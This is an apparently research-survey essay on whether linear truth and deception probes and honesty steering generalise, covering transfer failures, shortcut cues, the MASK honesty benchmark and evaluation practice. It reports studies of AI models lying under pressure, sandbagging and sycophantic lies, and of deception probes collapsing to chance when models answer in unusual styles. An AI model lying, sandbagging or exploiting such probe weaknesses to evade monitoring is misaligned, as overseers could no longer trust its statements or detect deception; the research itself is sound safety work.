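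*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) trained classifiers only on the letters and words of statements, with no access to a language model. They were 97 to 99% accurate on statements that compare two numbers, because the wording of the numbers reveals the answer. The same kind of classifier, trained on those statements and tested on Spanish–English translations, was 49% accurate because the translations lack that cue.

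Picking the best of many probes by luck also has too small an effect to explain most of the drops in this literature. With 400 true and 400 false statements, the AUROC of a probe that guesses at random has a standard error of about 0.02, so the best of 50 independent probes of this kind would score about 0.55 on average. Lucky selection could explain a reported score of 0.55, but not a drop from 0.95 on one dataset to 0.55 on another.

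### Correct answers on seven tasks

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained probes to predict whether a model's answer to a question was correct. They used seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics, and mainly studied Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. Probes trained on one of three general-knowledge datasets (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA) also worked on the other two. Between most other pairs of datasets, a transferred probe did much worse than one trained on the target task, and transfer was especially poor for the biology and mathematics datasets.

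Azizian and colleagues then compared the probes' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. It was below 0.5 for most pairs of tasks, but above 0.7 for TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They also trained sparse probes by replacing the penalty in the formula with λ‖θ‖₁, the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. The sparse probes worked as well as the original ones on their own tasks, but for most pairs of tasks, fewer than 15% of the activations they used were the same.

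A cosine of 0.4 is too high to call two probe directions "orthogonal". Activations in this model have 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions in that many dimensions almost always have a cosine within about 0.05 of zero. The small overlap between sparse probes is also weaker evidence than it seems that they rely on different information. When several activations carry the same information, the sparsity penalty tends to keep one and drop the others, and which one it keeps may depend on small differences in the data.

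Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on six tasks did not work well on a seventh, and neither did any weighted sum of the directions learned from each of the six tasks. They also tried a more flexible classifier made of 16 small networks. Even with the unfair advantage of having its settings chosen by its score on the target task, it did worse than an ordinary probe trained on that task.

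Selection is therefore a poor explanation, and a better one is that the probe learned a concept narrower than correctness. Answering a trivia question depends on recalling a name, whereas a model can go wrong at any step of a word problem. A probe that detects the model's familiarity with the subject would do well on the trivia sets and badly on the word problems.

The failures also make thresholds unreliable. Azizian and colleagues wanted probes trained on the other tasks to approve at most 30% of wrong answers. The probes approved 34% on average, and 69% or more in the worst fifth of cases. A cautious method of setting the threshold lowered the average to 9%, but the probes then approved only 24% of the correct answers.

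Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, found a similar split involving TruthfulQA. They computed each direction from fifty questions, as the average difference between activations on correct and incorrect answers. In two small models, the directions for school science, biology and TruthfulQA had absolute cosine similarities below 0.15. The science direction helped on related academic subjects but failed on TruthfulQA. The TruthfulQA direction picked the right answer on that benchmark 72 to 81% of the time, compared with 29 to 40% for the models' own probabilities. The experiment cannot show whether misconceptions involve a different concept from school science or the TruthfulQA direction partly detects negation and other cues of style. The paper now has a more sceptical title, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*.

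### Detectors of unsupported text

RAGTruth is a collection of model-written responses in which people marked everything that the supplied documents do not support. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, showed that much of the detectors' published success on RAGTruth comes from a single cue, the task each response was written for. LLaMA-2-7B produced unsupported content in 86% of its responses when turning structured data into text, 52% when answering questions and 46% when summarising.

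Dubanowska and colleagues tested a rule that labels every data-to-text response unsupported, regardless of its content. Across all tasks combined, the rule had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.73 for ReDeEP, a leading detector that uses a model's attention and other internal signals. On individual tasks, ReDeEP scored 0.40 on data-to-text, 0.64 on questions and 0.58 on summaries. The task is easy to detect from activations, since the structured data has a distinctive format that a linear probe recognised perfectly.

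Five detectors that had scored between 0.70 and 0.80 on RAGTruth as a whole fell to between 0.48 and 0.55, close to chance, when transferred to SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. A detector that had learned to recognise data-to-text examples would fail in this way, because SQuAD contains none.

In one of their tests, ReDeEP scored 0.62 on a dataset called Dolly with settings tuned for Dolly, and 0.50 with settings tuned for RAGTruth. On RAGTruth, using the settings tuned for Dolly lowered the score by only 0.03. These drops may not be adaptive overfitting, since tuned settings can do better because they suit a dataset and not by chance, but ReDeEP's score on a dataset does depend on having data from that dataset for tuning.

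Rathmayr and colleagues had more success with probes trained on RAGTruth. On HaluEval, these probes had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.94 for question answering, 0.68 to 0.80 for dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 for summaries. HaluEval's length cue may have inflated the question-answering scores. Length is also a cue in RAGTruth's questions, where it gives an AUROC of 0.71 by itself. When Rathmayr and colleagues compared only responses of similar length, their probe's score on RAGTruth fell from 0.894 to 0.881, so length explained little of it. Length could matter more on HaluEval.

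### Rewording and negation

Changing the wording of a statement while keeping the facts is a more controlled test. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on four datasets, including TruthfulQA, after adding typos, changing the word order, negating statements, and translating them into French and Spanish. On simple factual statements, probes for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of at least 0.96 before the changes. The less probable the altered text was under the model, the lower the AUC fell. The decline was steepest on MMLU, the exam benchmark, and much gentler on TruthfulQA.

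Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on each altered version, whereas a transfer test reuses the original probe. Reliance on a cue in the original wording therefore can't explain the decline. Layer selection can't explain it either, because they reported the best layer for every version. The models' activations apparently separate true from false less clearly when the wording is strange, so choosing a better direction might not fully fix an ordinary probe that fails on oddly worded data. Some of the loss may come from the alterations themselves, because typos can make a word unreadable and automatic translation introduces mistakes. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports more encouraging results. In medical questions, a change of register left the truth direction largely intact, although negation and a switch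 to another collection of questions caused failures.

Researchers often test probes on negated statements because negation separates truth from likelihood. "The city of Beijing is not in China" is false, but the word "China" is a likely continuation. Marks and Tegmark, who built many of the datasets used in this research, found that the truth of negated city statements had a correlation of −0.63 with the probability Llama-2-70B assigned them. For negated translations, the correlation was −0.89. A probe that had only learned to detect likely text would tend to score false statements above true ones on these datasets.

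In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. They counted any AUROC above 0.5, which is chance, as success, and this is a low bar. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama 2 7B. They worked on four with Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, on five with Llama 3.1 70B, and on all six with its instruction-tuned version. Bao and colleagues conclude that earlier failures were due more to weak models than to bad probes. On Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on simple statements also did better than chance on statements joined by "and" or "or", and generalized to question answering.

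As a control, Bao and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B random weights and refitted the probes on one topic. The AUROC fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the original score depended on the model's trained weights and not just on the fitting. The control is weaker evidence against surface cues, because a trained model also represents style better than a random one does.

These results cast some doubt on the idea that ITI works by finding a general truth direction. ITI's original gains were on LLaMA-7B and Alpaca, which are older than the models on which every probe failed on negated statements. The newer models have more consistent truth directions, but ITI's benefit on them is much less certain.

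Garg used text-only classifiers to test whether wording alone could explain transfer, a control that many transfer studies lack. When trained on affirmative and negated statements about cities and tested on negated statements about translations, the classifiers were 50% accurate. Probes on the same data reached 96 to 99%. Wording therefore can't explain this transfer, at least not the kind that short sequences of letters and words can capture. Training on both forms probably helped, because "not" then appears in true and false statements equally often.

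Negated statements are very simple, and they still don't separate truth from what most people believe, which is the distinction TruthfulQA was built to test. About 1,500 probes for Llama-2-13B-chat were trained on 18 datasets that are more varied. Of the probes from the middle and late layers, 36% reached more than 80% of the accuracy of a probe trained on the target data, and the best probe averaged 93%. But these percentages don't correct for guessing. If a target-trained probe is 70% accurate on a yes/no task, random guessing, at 50% accuracy, already reaches 71% of that, and a probe needs only 56% accuracy to reach 80%.

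### One truth direction or many

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tried to reconcile the two sides in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They propose that a model has some directions that distinguish true statements from false ones for nearly every kind of truth, some that do so for only one kind, and others in between. An ordinary probe picks up a mixture of these directions.

Ying and colleagues ran their main tests on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. A probe trained on any one of these worked well on the others. They used the same transfer scores to choose the layer and the type of probe, so the scores are slightly inflated. The probes may also have picked up on a shared cue, since one language model wrote the true and false statements for four of the five kinds. But the ethical examples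 came from an existing dataset, and probes transferred to those as well.

The probes failed on two kinds of lying, with AUROCs of about 0.55. In the sycophantic set, the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the "expectation-inverted" set, the user asks the model to play a dishonest person, so a true statement breaks the user's expectation and counts as the lie.

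Selection cannot explain a fall from above 0.95 to 0.55, and these failures reflect the labels more than the probes. A perfect detector of factual truth should rank the expectation-inverted set backwards, because its labels are reversed. Consistent with this, probes trained on that set scored about 0.28 on the ordinary kinds of truth. The sycophantic set is a fairer test of honesty, but it measures whether the model departed from its own earlier answer rather than whether a statement is true.

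*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a related ambiguity. If the model answers truthfully in every training example, the correct answer is always also the answer the model is about to give. A probe could learn to detect either one, and more data of the same kind would not reveal which. The difference appears only when the model gives false answers.

Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all the sets together, and they take its good performance on all of them as evidence that a general truth direction exists. But one direction can work on several datasets without representing anything they share. Suppose true and false city facts differ along a vector u, and true and false sums differ along a vector v at right angles to it. A probe that points along u + v can separate both, as long as sums vary little along u and city facts vary little along v. Azizian and colleagues found something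 close to this. Adding up their separately trained probes worked about as well as training one probe on all seven tasks, and leaving out the target task made the probe much worse. The transfer between kinds of truth that Ying and colleagues found without joint training is therefore better evidence for a shared direction.

The two papers also disagree about how to measure the angle between probes. Ying and colleagues point out that their activations vary along fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions, and that the rest mostly add noise to an ordinary cosine. They use instead

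cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A · w_Bᵀ Σ w_B),

where w_A and w_B are the two probes' weights and Σ is the covariance of the test activations. This measure predicts transfer almost perfectly (R² = 0.98, against 0.56 for the ordinary cosine). That is less of a discovery than it sounds, because the formula is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If the new probe gives nearly the same scores as one that works, it will work too. The comparison does show that two probes can have a low ordinary cosine and still agree on nearly every statement, which weakens the geometric part of Azizian and colleagues' argument but not their transfer results.

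The general direction may also depend on a model's training. Probes trained on ordinary kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama, but only 0.62 in the chat version.

### Deception probes in 2026

Deception probes try to detect when a model is misleading someone. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on simple instructed lies and role-play. The probes reached AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 on more realistic scenarios.

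Transfer was much less reliable in later tests. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tested probes on four sizes of Gemma 3, a family of open Google models. Every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data. Kumar then had the models respond in eight styles, such as pirate talk, slang and Shakespearean English. The average AUROC fell to 0.76 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.49 for the 27-billion-parameter model.

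When Kumar added four of the styles to the training data, the AUROC on the other four rose to 0.979 and 0.983. This suggests that the activations already contained the information, and that the narrow training set had let the probe rely on something tied to the neutral style. It is less clear that the information concerns deception. The data came from system prompts that told the model to be honest or to lie, and 29 to 41% of the supposedly deceptive answers were correct, so a probe may be detecting the instruction rather than the lie.

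Kumar also rejects the idea of a single deception direction, partly because the direction along which the data varied most gave an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80. That test is too strict, because a linear probe fitted to all the dimensions is also a single direction, and it scored 0.998 or more. The probes' failure to transfer between kinds of deception is stronger evidence against one direction that covers them all.

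*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) includes the comparison that a transfer table needs, between a probe from another dataset and one trained on the target:

| Tested on | Trained on other data | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, confirming a lie | 0.874 | 0.936 |
| Insider trading, first report | 0.706 | 0.950 |
| Sandbagging (deliberately poor answers) | 0.606 | 0.869 |

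The activations again contained the information, but the probe used the wrong direction. The researchers split the activations into components and had a language model pick the ones that looked like deception in general, based on the examples that activated them most and least. Probes limited to those components closed 78% of the gap to the best possible choice of components on the first reports, and 25% on sandbagging. The components the original probe relied on most appeared to encode surface features of its training data.

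High transfer scores can also come from a superficial cue shared by the training and test data. *Rift* (2026) reports an AUC of 1.000 for every combination of geography, science and history. The experiment used only 12 facts per subject and did not test the probe on another format, so the probe may have detected a common prompt template. The AUC was at least 0.965 at every layer, including the earliest, which is also more consistent with detecting a superficial feature than an abstract concept of deception.

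Some researchers no longer aim for a universal detector. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* attributes 70% of the variation in probes' performance to the instruction the model was given when the training data was collected. An earlier version, *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026), recommends a separate probe for each threat. If kinds of deception differ enough to need separate probes, we should expect even a well-fitted probe to transfer poorly between them.

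A probe's result can depend on which tokens are averaged. A LessWrong post, *a deception probe result changed when i averaged different*, follows up an experiment in which probes trained on role-play ranked sandbagging backwards in five models, with AUROCs of 0.16 to 0.27. Averaging only the last four tokens was chosen as an alternative on one Llama model, and the analysis was fixed before it was run on another. On the second model, the AUROC was 0.22 with the whole response and 0.58 with the last four tokens. The result could reflect a cue about where the questions came from, because knowing only each question's source collection would give an AUROC of 0.95 on this data.

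A researcher who tried both averages and reported the better one would have reported a slightly useful ranking instead of a backwards one. The difference is far larger than the 0.002 that Rathmayr and colleagues measured for selection among similar settings. With 912 test examples, it can't be just luck, so it would probably recur on more sandbagging data of the same kind. The sandbagging scores don't show whether the last four tokens would also be the better choice for another kind of deception.

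## Whether steering towards truth helps on other tests

Steering has raised scores on tests that were not used to find the directions or choose the settings. The gains range from 1.5 percentage points for ITI on trivia questions to almost 28 points for a 2026 method on the honesty benchmark MASK. These gains cannot come from fitting TruthfulQA's 817 questions. However, the clearest gains are on tests where the model only has to recognise the right answer, or already gives it when not pressed to lie. There is much less evidence that steering helps a model find right answers it would otherwise miss.

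### ITI with its settings frozen

Li and colleagues ran ITI on Natural Questions (3,610 real Google queries), TriviaQA and MMLU without changing the directions or settings they had found on TruthfulQA. The results for LLaMA-7B were (in %):

| Test | Without ITI | With ITI | Gain (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 46.6 | 51.3 | 4.7 |
| TriviaQA | 89.6 | 91.1 | 1.5 |
| MMLU | 35.7 | 40.2 | 4.5 |

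Natural Questions and TriviaQA supply true answers but no false ones, so Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write the most plausible-sounding false answer to each question. LLaMA got a question right if it gave the true answer a higher probability than the false one. MMLU already comes with several answer options per question.

In all three tests, therefore, the model ranks ready-made answers, as it does in TruthfulQA's multiple-choice track. Li and colleagues suggest that MMLU showed a "stronger improvement" because it is similar to TruthfulQA, but the gain on Natural Questions was slightly larger.

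These gains are much smaller than ITI's 13 pp gain on TruthfulQA, which was for free-form answers. On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, ITI raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy by only 0.2 to 3.1 pp, depending on the set-up, so the multiple-choice gain did not shrink on the other tests. But Li and colleagues did not score free-form answers on those tests, so the larger gain that made ITI well known remains untested there.

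The gain on Natural Questions is too large to be chance, since the margin of error is at most about 2.3 pp, but it could still have little to do with truth. Without ITI, LLaMA did worse than a coin flip, so something about GPT-4's false answers made LLaMA more likely to pick them. They may have expressed common mistakes, or they may have been shorter or more fluent than the true ones. If ITI only made LLaMA less likely to pick answers with such wording, the score would also rise. Steering along a random direction would have been a useful control, as it was on TruthfulQA, but the transfer results compare ITI only with the unmodified model.

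ITI also made LLaMA worse at predicting ordinary web text. Its cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability of the actual next token, rose from 2.16 to 2.48. That is like choosing among 11.9 equally likely tokens instead of 8.7.

### How MASK measures honesty

MASK tests for something closer to the problem ITI was meant to fix, a model that "knows" something but does not say it. Ren and colleagues built each example around a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to say something false, for instance by asking for a press statement on behalf of someone who wants the rate to look low.

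The evaluator also asks about the same fact neutrally in separate prompts, repeating the question three times and, for yes/no propositions, adding two indirect questions. If the answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief. A judge model then works out which value of the proposition each response supports, and a program compares the statement made under pressure with the belief. The model has lied if the two conflict, for example if it believes the rate was above 5% but writes that it was not.

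Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automated labels on 86.4%. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards, outside its role, whether it had lied, and its replies matched the automated labels in 83.6% of cases.

MASK's honesty score is one minus the share of examples on which the model lies. Evasive answers do not count as lies, and neither do answers on matters where the model has no consistent belief. If a model lies on 50 of 100 examples, tells the truth on 30 and evades 20, its score is 50%. Steering that turned 20 of the lies into evasions would raise the score to 70% without adding any honest statements. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a model that always evades would count as never lying, and that MASK does not separately measure lies of omission.

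### A direction found without MASK

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) report the largest gains on MASK in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They took their honesty direction from 50 scenarios of their own. In each, the model plays an assistant that has made a mistake, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. Each scenario has two prompts that differ only in the last instruction, which tells the model either to report truthfully or to deflect. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to distinguish the activations for truthful responses from those for deflecting ones.

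They compared three ways to steer along this direction. The simplest adds the same vector at every token, much as ITI does. The other two leave a token alone if its activation is already on the honest side of the boundary. One of them, which could be called target steering, works as follows. Let ρ be the position of an activation *h* along the unit direction v, and m the position of the boundary. The method changes *h* to

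*h* + (s − ρ)v if ρ < m,

and otherwise does nothing. The target s lies α standard deviations beyond the average honest response. The third method, mirror steering, reflects a dishonest activation across the boundary, so activations far on the wrong side move a long way and those near the boundary hardly move.

Herbster and colleagues chose the layer and strength on 112 further scenarios of their own and reused them unchanged on MASK. The search covered up to 80 layers, 19 strengths across the three methods, and two choices of which tokens to steer, or about 3,000 combinations. That is enough to inflate the scores on the 112 scenarios, but it cannot inflate the MASK scores in the same way, because MASK had no part in the search. The results (in %) were:

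| Steering | MASK, Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU, Llama-3.3-70B | MASK, Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6 | 82.2 | 63.2 |
| Same vector at every token | 77.1 | about 69 | 78.8 |
| Target | 81.2 | 65.8 | 78.4 |
| Mirror | 75.5 | 78.9 | 76.0 |

The best result on Llama came with a loss of 16 pp on MMLU. Herbster and colleagues explain that many harmless tokens fall on the dishonest side of the boundary in this model, so target steering alters them too. This damage could raise the MASK score if an impaired model evades more often or no longer has consistent beliefs. But it cannot explain all of the gains, since mirror steering gained 22 pp with a loss of about 3 pp on MMLU, and target steering lowered Qwen's MMLU score by less than 1 pp.

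A more serious doubt is whether the direction represents honesty or resistance to an instruction. The training prompts differed only in an instruction to be honest or to deflect, and MASK's prompts also push the model towards a falsehood. On the researchers' own scenarios, target steering raised Llama's honesty rating from 24 to 77 out of 100 when applied to all tokens, including the prompt's, but only to 42 when applied to the response alone. Herbster and colleagues suggest that steering the prompt weakens the malicious instruction before the model starts to write. That would help against such instructions, but it might not help when a model repeats a misconception without being told to.

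They also tried the direction on tests that look less like its training data. In Among Us, a game in which hidden impostors deceive their crewmates, they steered only the impostors. The crewmates' win rate rose from 49% to 95% with target steering and to 80% with mirror steering. The researchers attribute these gains to the impostors' honesty rather than weaker play because, they say, neither method measurably reduces ability. Their MMLU result contradicts this for target steering, so the mirror steering result is better evidence that honesty caused the gain.

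In another test, they fine-tuned Llama on risky financial data, which lowered its MASK score from 56.3% to 46.2% and made 40.7% of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned. Target steering with the original model's direction raised the MASK score to 79.4% but reduced misaligned answers only to 24.2%. The direction therefore still worked after fine-tuning, but it improved honesty more than it reduced the model's other bad behaviour.

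### Steering tuned on part of MASK

Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, used MASK for tuning as well as testing. They spread the steering over many layers, giving layer ℓ the strength

α_ℓ = exp( −(ℓ − μ)² / 2σ² ).

The strength is greatest at layer μ and fades on both sides. If μ is 16 and σ is 4, layer 16 gets a strength of 1, layers 12 and 20 get 0.61, and layer 4 gets almost nothing.

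All seven models they tested became more honest than without steering. In six of them, the schedule also beat steering at a single layer, although the paper's conclusion gives the number as five. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 20.8% to 38.0%. Single-layer steering was unpredictable, as three of the other models show (in %):

| Model | No steering | Single layer | Depth schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.9 |
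| Qwen 2.5 14B | 23.4 | 20.9 | 30.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.9 | 40.7 | 32.9 |

Góral and colleagues chose the layers, strengths and widths on a quarter of MASK, then reported the average over the whole benchmark, including that quarter. The overlap matters little for the main result. If they used MASK's 1,000 public examples, the tuning quarter had 250. Picking the best of 50 equally good, independent settings would then inflate the score on that quarter by about 7 pp and the overall average by less than 2 pp. Most of Llama's 17 pp gain would remain, as would most of the 7 pp gains on the two Qwen models.

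The paper does not specify which texts the honest and dishonest examples for the directions came from, which makes it harder to judge how closely those examples resemble MASK. The settings also only have to work on MASK, unlike those of Herbster and colleagues.

The two papers' scores are probably not comparable. On Ren and colleagues' measure, smaller models tend to be more honest, but the small models here start near 20% while Llama-3.3-70B starts at 53.6%. This is most likely because Góral and colleagues count only explicitly honest answers, while Herbster and colleagues also give credit for evasions. If so, evasions alone cannot explain the gains from the depth schedule, but they could explain part of the larger gains on Llama-3.3-70B.

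### Simpler ways to make a model honest

Ren and colleagues tested an obvious alternative, a sentence at the start of the prompt asking the model to be honest and truthful. It raised the MASK score of Llama-2-7B by 12.2 pp and that of Llama-2-13B by 8.8 pp. Their comparison method, LoRRA, trains small add-on modules to move the model's activations in an honest direction. It gained less on the smaller model (6.6 pp) and more on the larger one (13.1 pp). Neither of the later steering papers compares its method with such a prompt on MASK, so a prompt alone might achieve some of their gains.

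In November 2025, Anthropic researchers compared many honesty methods on models that make statements they apparently believe to be false. According to *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a summary of that work, simple approaches did best across five test settings. General fine-tuning for honesty raised the honesty rate from 27% to 65%. Asking the model separately whether its own statement was a lie worked well for detecting lies, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.88. The digest *AI Safety at the Frontier* also ranks fine-tuning first for honesty but describes lie detection as hard.

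Anyone who can steer a model's activations can usually fine-tune it too, although fine-tuning is not an inference-time method. Fine-tuning is less dependable for building lie detectors. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) found in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* that fine-tuned detectors barely beat prompted ones on unfamiliar kinds of lies, and that larger prompted models often did better.

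Steering did poorly in Anthropic's comparison. Herbster and colleagues report that it reduced dishonesty by 15% there, while their own method reduced it by 60% on MASK, where Llama's dishonest answers fell from 46.4% to 18.8%. They attribute much of the difference to better training examples and a careful search for the right layer. This is plausible, since the choice of layer mattered a great deal in their own experiments, but the two teams' set-ups also differed in other ways.

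Training a model to say false things may also change what it believes, which makes results on deliberately dishonest models harder to interpret. Cooney, Africa and Irving, in *Did you lie?*, found that many such models do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. An honesty method cannot make a model reveal a belief it no longer has. A low score for steering on such a model could therefore mean either that steering failed or that there was no lie to correct.

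### Detecting an error without correcting it

On MASK, the model usually has the right answer available and only has to state it, whereas a wrong answer to an open trivia question often means that the model does not know the right one. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a direction that predicts such errors can also be used to correct them.

They tested seven models, with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, on 500 TriviaQA questions. For each model, they computed the difference between the average activations on correct and incorrect answers, then added a multiple of this difference to the activations at one layer just before the answer began. They tried six strengths, from three standard deviations in one direction to three in the other. None of the 42 combinations of model and strength corrected a wrong answer.

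The probes were not very good detectors, with AUCs from 0.58 to 0.73. For the five largest models, the probability the model gave its own answer worked better. On Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the probe had an AUC of 0.671, compared with 0.752 for the model's probability.

Roy and colleagues used a much narrower intervention than ITI, which changes dozens of heads at every token, and they acknowledge this limitation. Correction also stayed at 0% even when they let the models sample tokens at random instead of greedily. Random sampling should correct at least a few wrong answers without any steering, so exact zeros suggest a fault in the intervention or in the count. The number of answers that changed at all would help show which, but they do not report it.

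Still, there is good reason to expect that steering will fail to correct some errors that a probe can detect. Before a model answers, its activations may show that it does not recognise the person in the question, and a probe can use this to predict an error. Pushing the activations towards "recognised" does not supply the missing answer, and may only make the model guess with more confidence. ITI's gain on TriviaQA does not contradict this, because that test supplied the correct answer and the model only had to prefer it.

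### Why steering works on some inputs and not others

Even when a model has the relevant knowledge, one steering vector may not suit every input. Earlier work found that steering can have the opposite of the intended effect on many inputs. Braun (2025) looked for the cause in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 datasets about the behaviour and personality of AI assistants.

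Like ITI's truth directions, these steering vectors are average differences between the activations for wanted and unwanted answers. Braun found that steering was more reliable when the differences for individual examples pointed in similar directions. For example, if two examples give the differences (1, 1) and (1, −1), their average is (1, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with it. If the differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is the same but the similarity is only 0.32, so the vector leaves out most of the difference between the two answers in either example.

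Steering also worked better when the activations for wanted and unwanted answers overlapped less along the vector. Herbster and colleagues' results fit this pattern. In Llama, compassionate and dismissive responses were almost completely separate, while honest and dishonest ones partly overlapped. Mirror steering recovered 82% of the compassion that a malicious prompt had removed, but only 55% of the honesty.

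Changing the training prompts did not solve the problem. Braun compared seven types of prompt. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but had similar overall success, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. This suggests that some behaviours do not correspond to a single direction, whichever examples a researcher chooses. Braun did not test ITI, but TruthfulQA mixes superstitions, legal myths and misquotations, so the differences between its true and false answers could easily point in several directions.

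### What transfer rules out

Memorising features of TruthfulQA's particular questions should not improve scores on Natural Questions or MMLU. ITI improved both with its settings frozen, so adaptive overfitting cannot be its only effect. The case against overfitting is stronger for the direction that Herbster and colleagues used, because neither its training examples nor its settings came from an established benchmark.

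A gain on one more test does not show that a method works generally. ITI's three tests share a format with TruthfulQA, and MASK's prompts put pressure on the model, as do the scenarios used to derive the honesty direction. A gain specific to that format or that kind of pressure would still appear on these tests.

Researchers can also overfit to MASK through repeated use, as they may have with TruthfulQA. Góral and colleagues have already tuned on MASK. For a score near 50%, the standard error is 1.6 pp on MASK's 1,000 public examples, only slightly lower than the 1.75 pp on TruthfulQA's 817 questions. To guard against overfitting, Ren and colleagues held back another 500 examples, which Scale Labs uses as a private evaluation set. Neither steering paper reports a separate score on those examples.

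## How to evaluate a new honesty method

A team with a new honesty method should tune it on one set of questions, freeze it, and test it once on questions not used in the tuning. A convincing test also needs more questions than most papers use. Even a test on all 817 TruthfulQA questions will reliably detect only a true gain of about 4.3 percentage points or more, if the two systems being compared get different marks on about a fifth of the questions.

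Published guidance covers part of how to evaluate a new honesty method. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains the statistics for comparing two language models, and *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* includes a checklist for truthfulness research. Neither deals with repeated tuning on the same questions. The table lists the steps in the order a team would take them. Steps marked "inferred" are based on what went wrong in earlier evaluations, not on published recommendations for honesty methods.

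| Step | Error it prevents | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work out how many questions the test needs | a test too small to detect the gain | perhaps thousands of new questions | Miller |
| Split the data by question and topic | the same misconception in the fitting and test data | a harder test | by question: Namjoo and colleagues; by topic: inferred |
| Fit and select only on development data | selection on the test questions | about four times the computing, with nested cross-validation | standard statistical practice |
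| Log every configuration scored | hidden selection | almost nothing | inferred |
| Tune the baselines as hard as the method | a gain that comes from tuning alone | as much computing again for each baseline | temperature: Sun; the rest: inferred |
| Freeze everything and test once | choices made in the light of the result | no second attempt | preregistration in other sciences |
| Run the frozen method on a second benchmark | a benchmark-specific gain | one more run | Li and colleagues did this for ITI |
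| Have other judge models mark the same answers | a gain that depends on one judge | about 3,300 judgments for two extra judges | Sun |
| Compare gains on questions with and without style cues | style mistaken for truth | almost nothing | inferred, using TruthfulQA-476 |

### Keeping the tuning away from the test

A random split can put one question about broken mirrors in the development data and another in the test data. A steering vector fitted on the first may then help with the second only because both concern the same superstition. Keeping all questions on a topic in the same set avoids this. TruthfulQA's 38 categories are a convenient starting point, but a team should also look for related questions in different categories. The score will probably be lower than with a random split, because the method is tested on topics it wasn't tuned on.

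The simplest design uses half the questions for development and half for one final test, but this wastes data when there are only 817. Nested cross-validation uses every question for testing without letting any question influence the settings under which the method answers it:

1. Divide the questions into five groups, keeping each topic within one group.
2. Set one group aside. On the other four, run an ordinary cross-validation for every candidate setting and pick the best setting.
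3. Fit the method on those four groups with that setting, and score it on the group set aside.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the five groups, and pool the marks.

Li and colleagues used two-fold cross-validation for ITI's truth directions, but not for the sweep over attention heads and intervention strengths. A nested version would have repeated that sweep, and the choice between kinds of direction, inside each fold.

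The extra protection of nested cross-validation takes more computing time. With 50 candidate settings, ordinary cross-validation scores 50 × 817 = 40,850 answers. Nested cross-validation scores each setting on about 654 questions in each of five rounds, or about 163,000 answers in all. This is practical for a 7-billion-parameter model that gives short answers, but much less so for a 70-billion-parameter model that reasons at length.

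The five rounds may pick five different settings, so the pooled score measures the tuning procedure, not any one version of the method. To get a version to release, the team runs step 2 once more on all the questions. Large differences in steering strength across rounds are worth reporting because they mean the best strength depends heavily on the sample.

Nested cross-validation fails if the team looks at the pooled score, redesigns the method and runs the procedure again. Dwork and colleagues point out that neither cross-validation nor resampling solves this problem, because the team is still choosing and checking the method on the same data. Nested cross-validation also can't undo earlier teams' use of TruthfulQA, so a method that builds on ITI needs new questions for an independent test.

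Readers can estimate how much selection took place if the team logs everything it scored. The log should cover abandoned designs, layers, strengths, prompts, judge instructions and any scores the team looked at but did not report, along with the questions used each time. The published grids for TruthX and TruthFlow contain only part of this information. Keeping the log automatically takes almost no effort if every run goes through the same script. Reconstructing the log afterwards is much less reliable, as the missing records in Sun's study illustrate.

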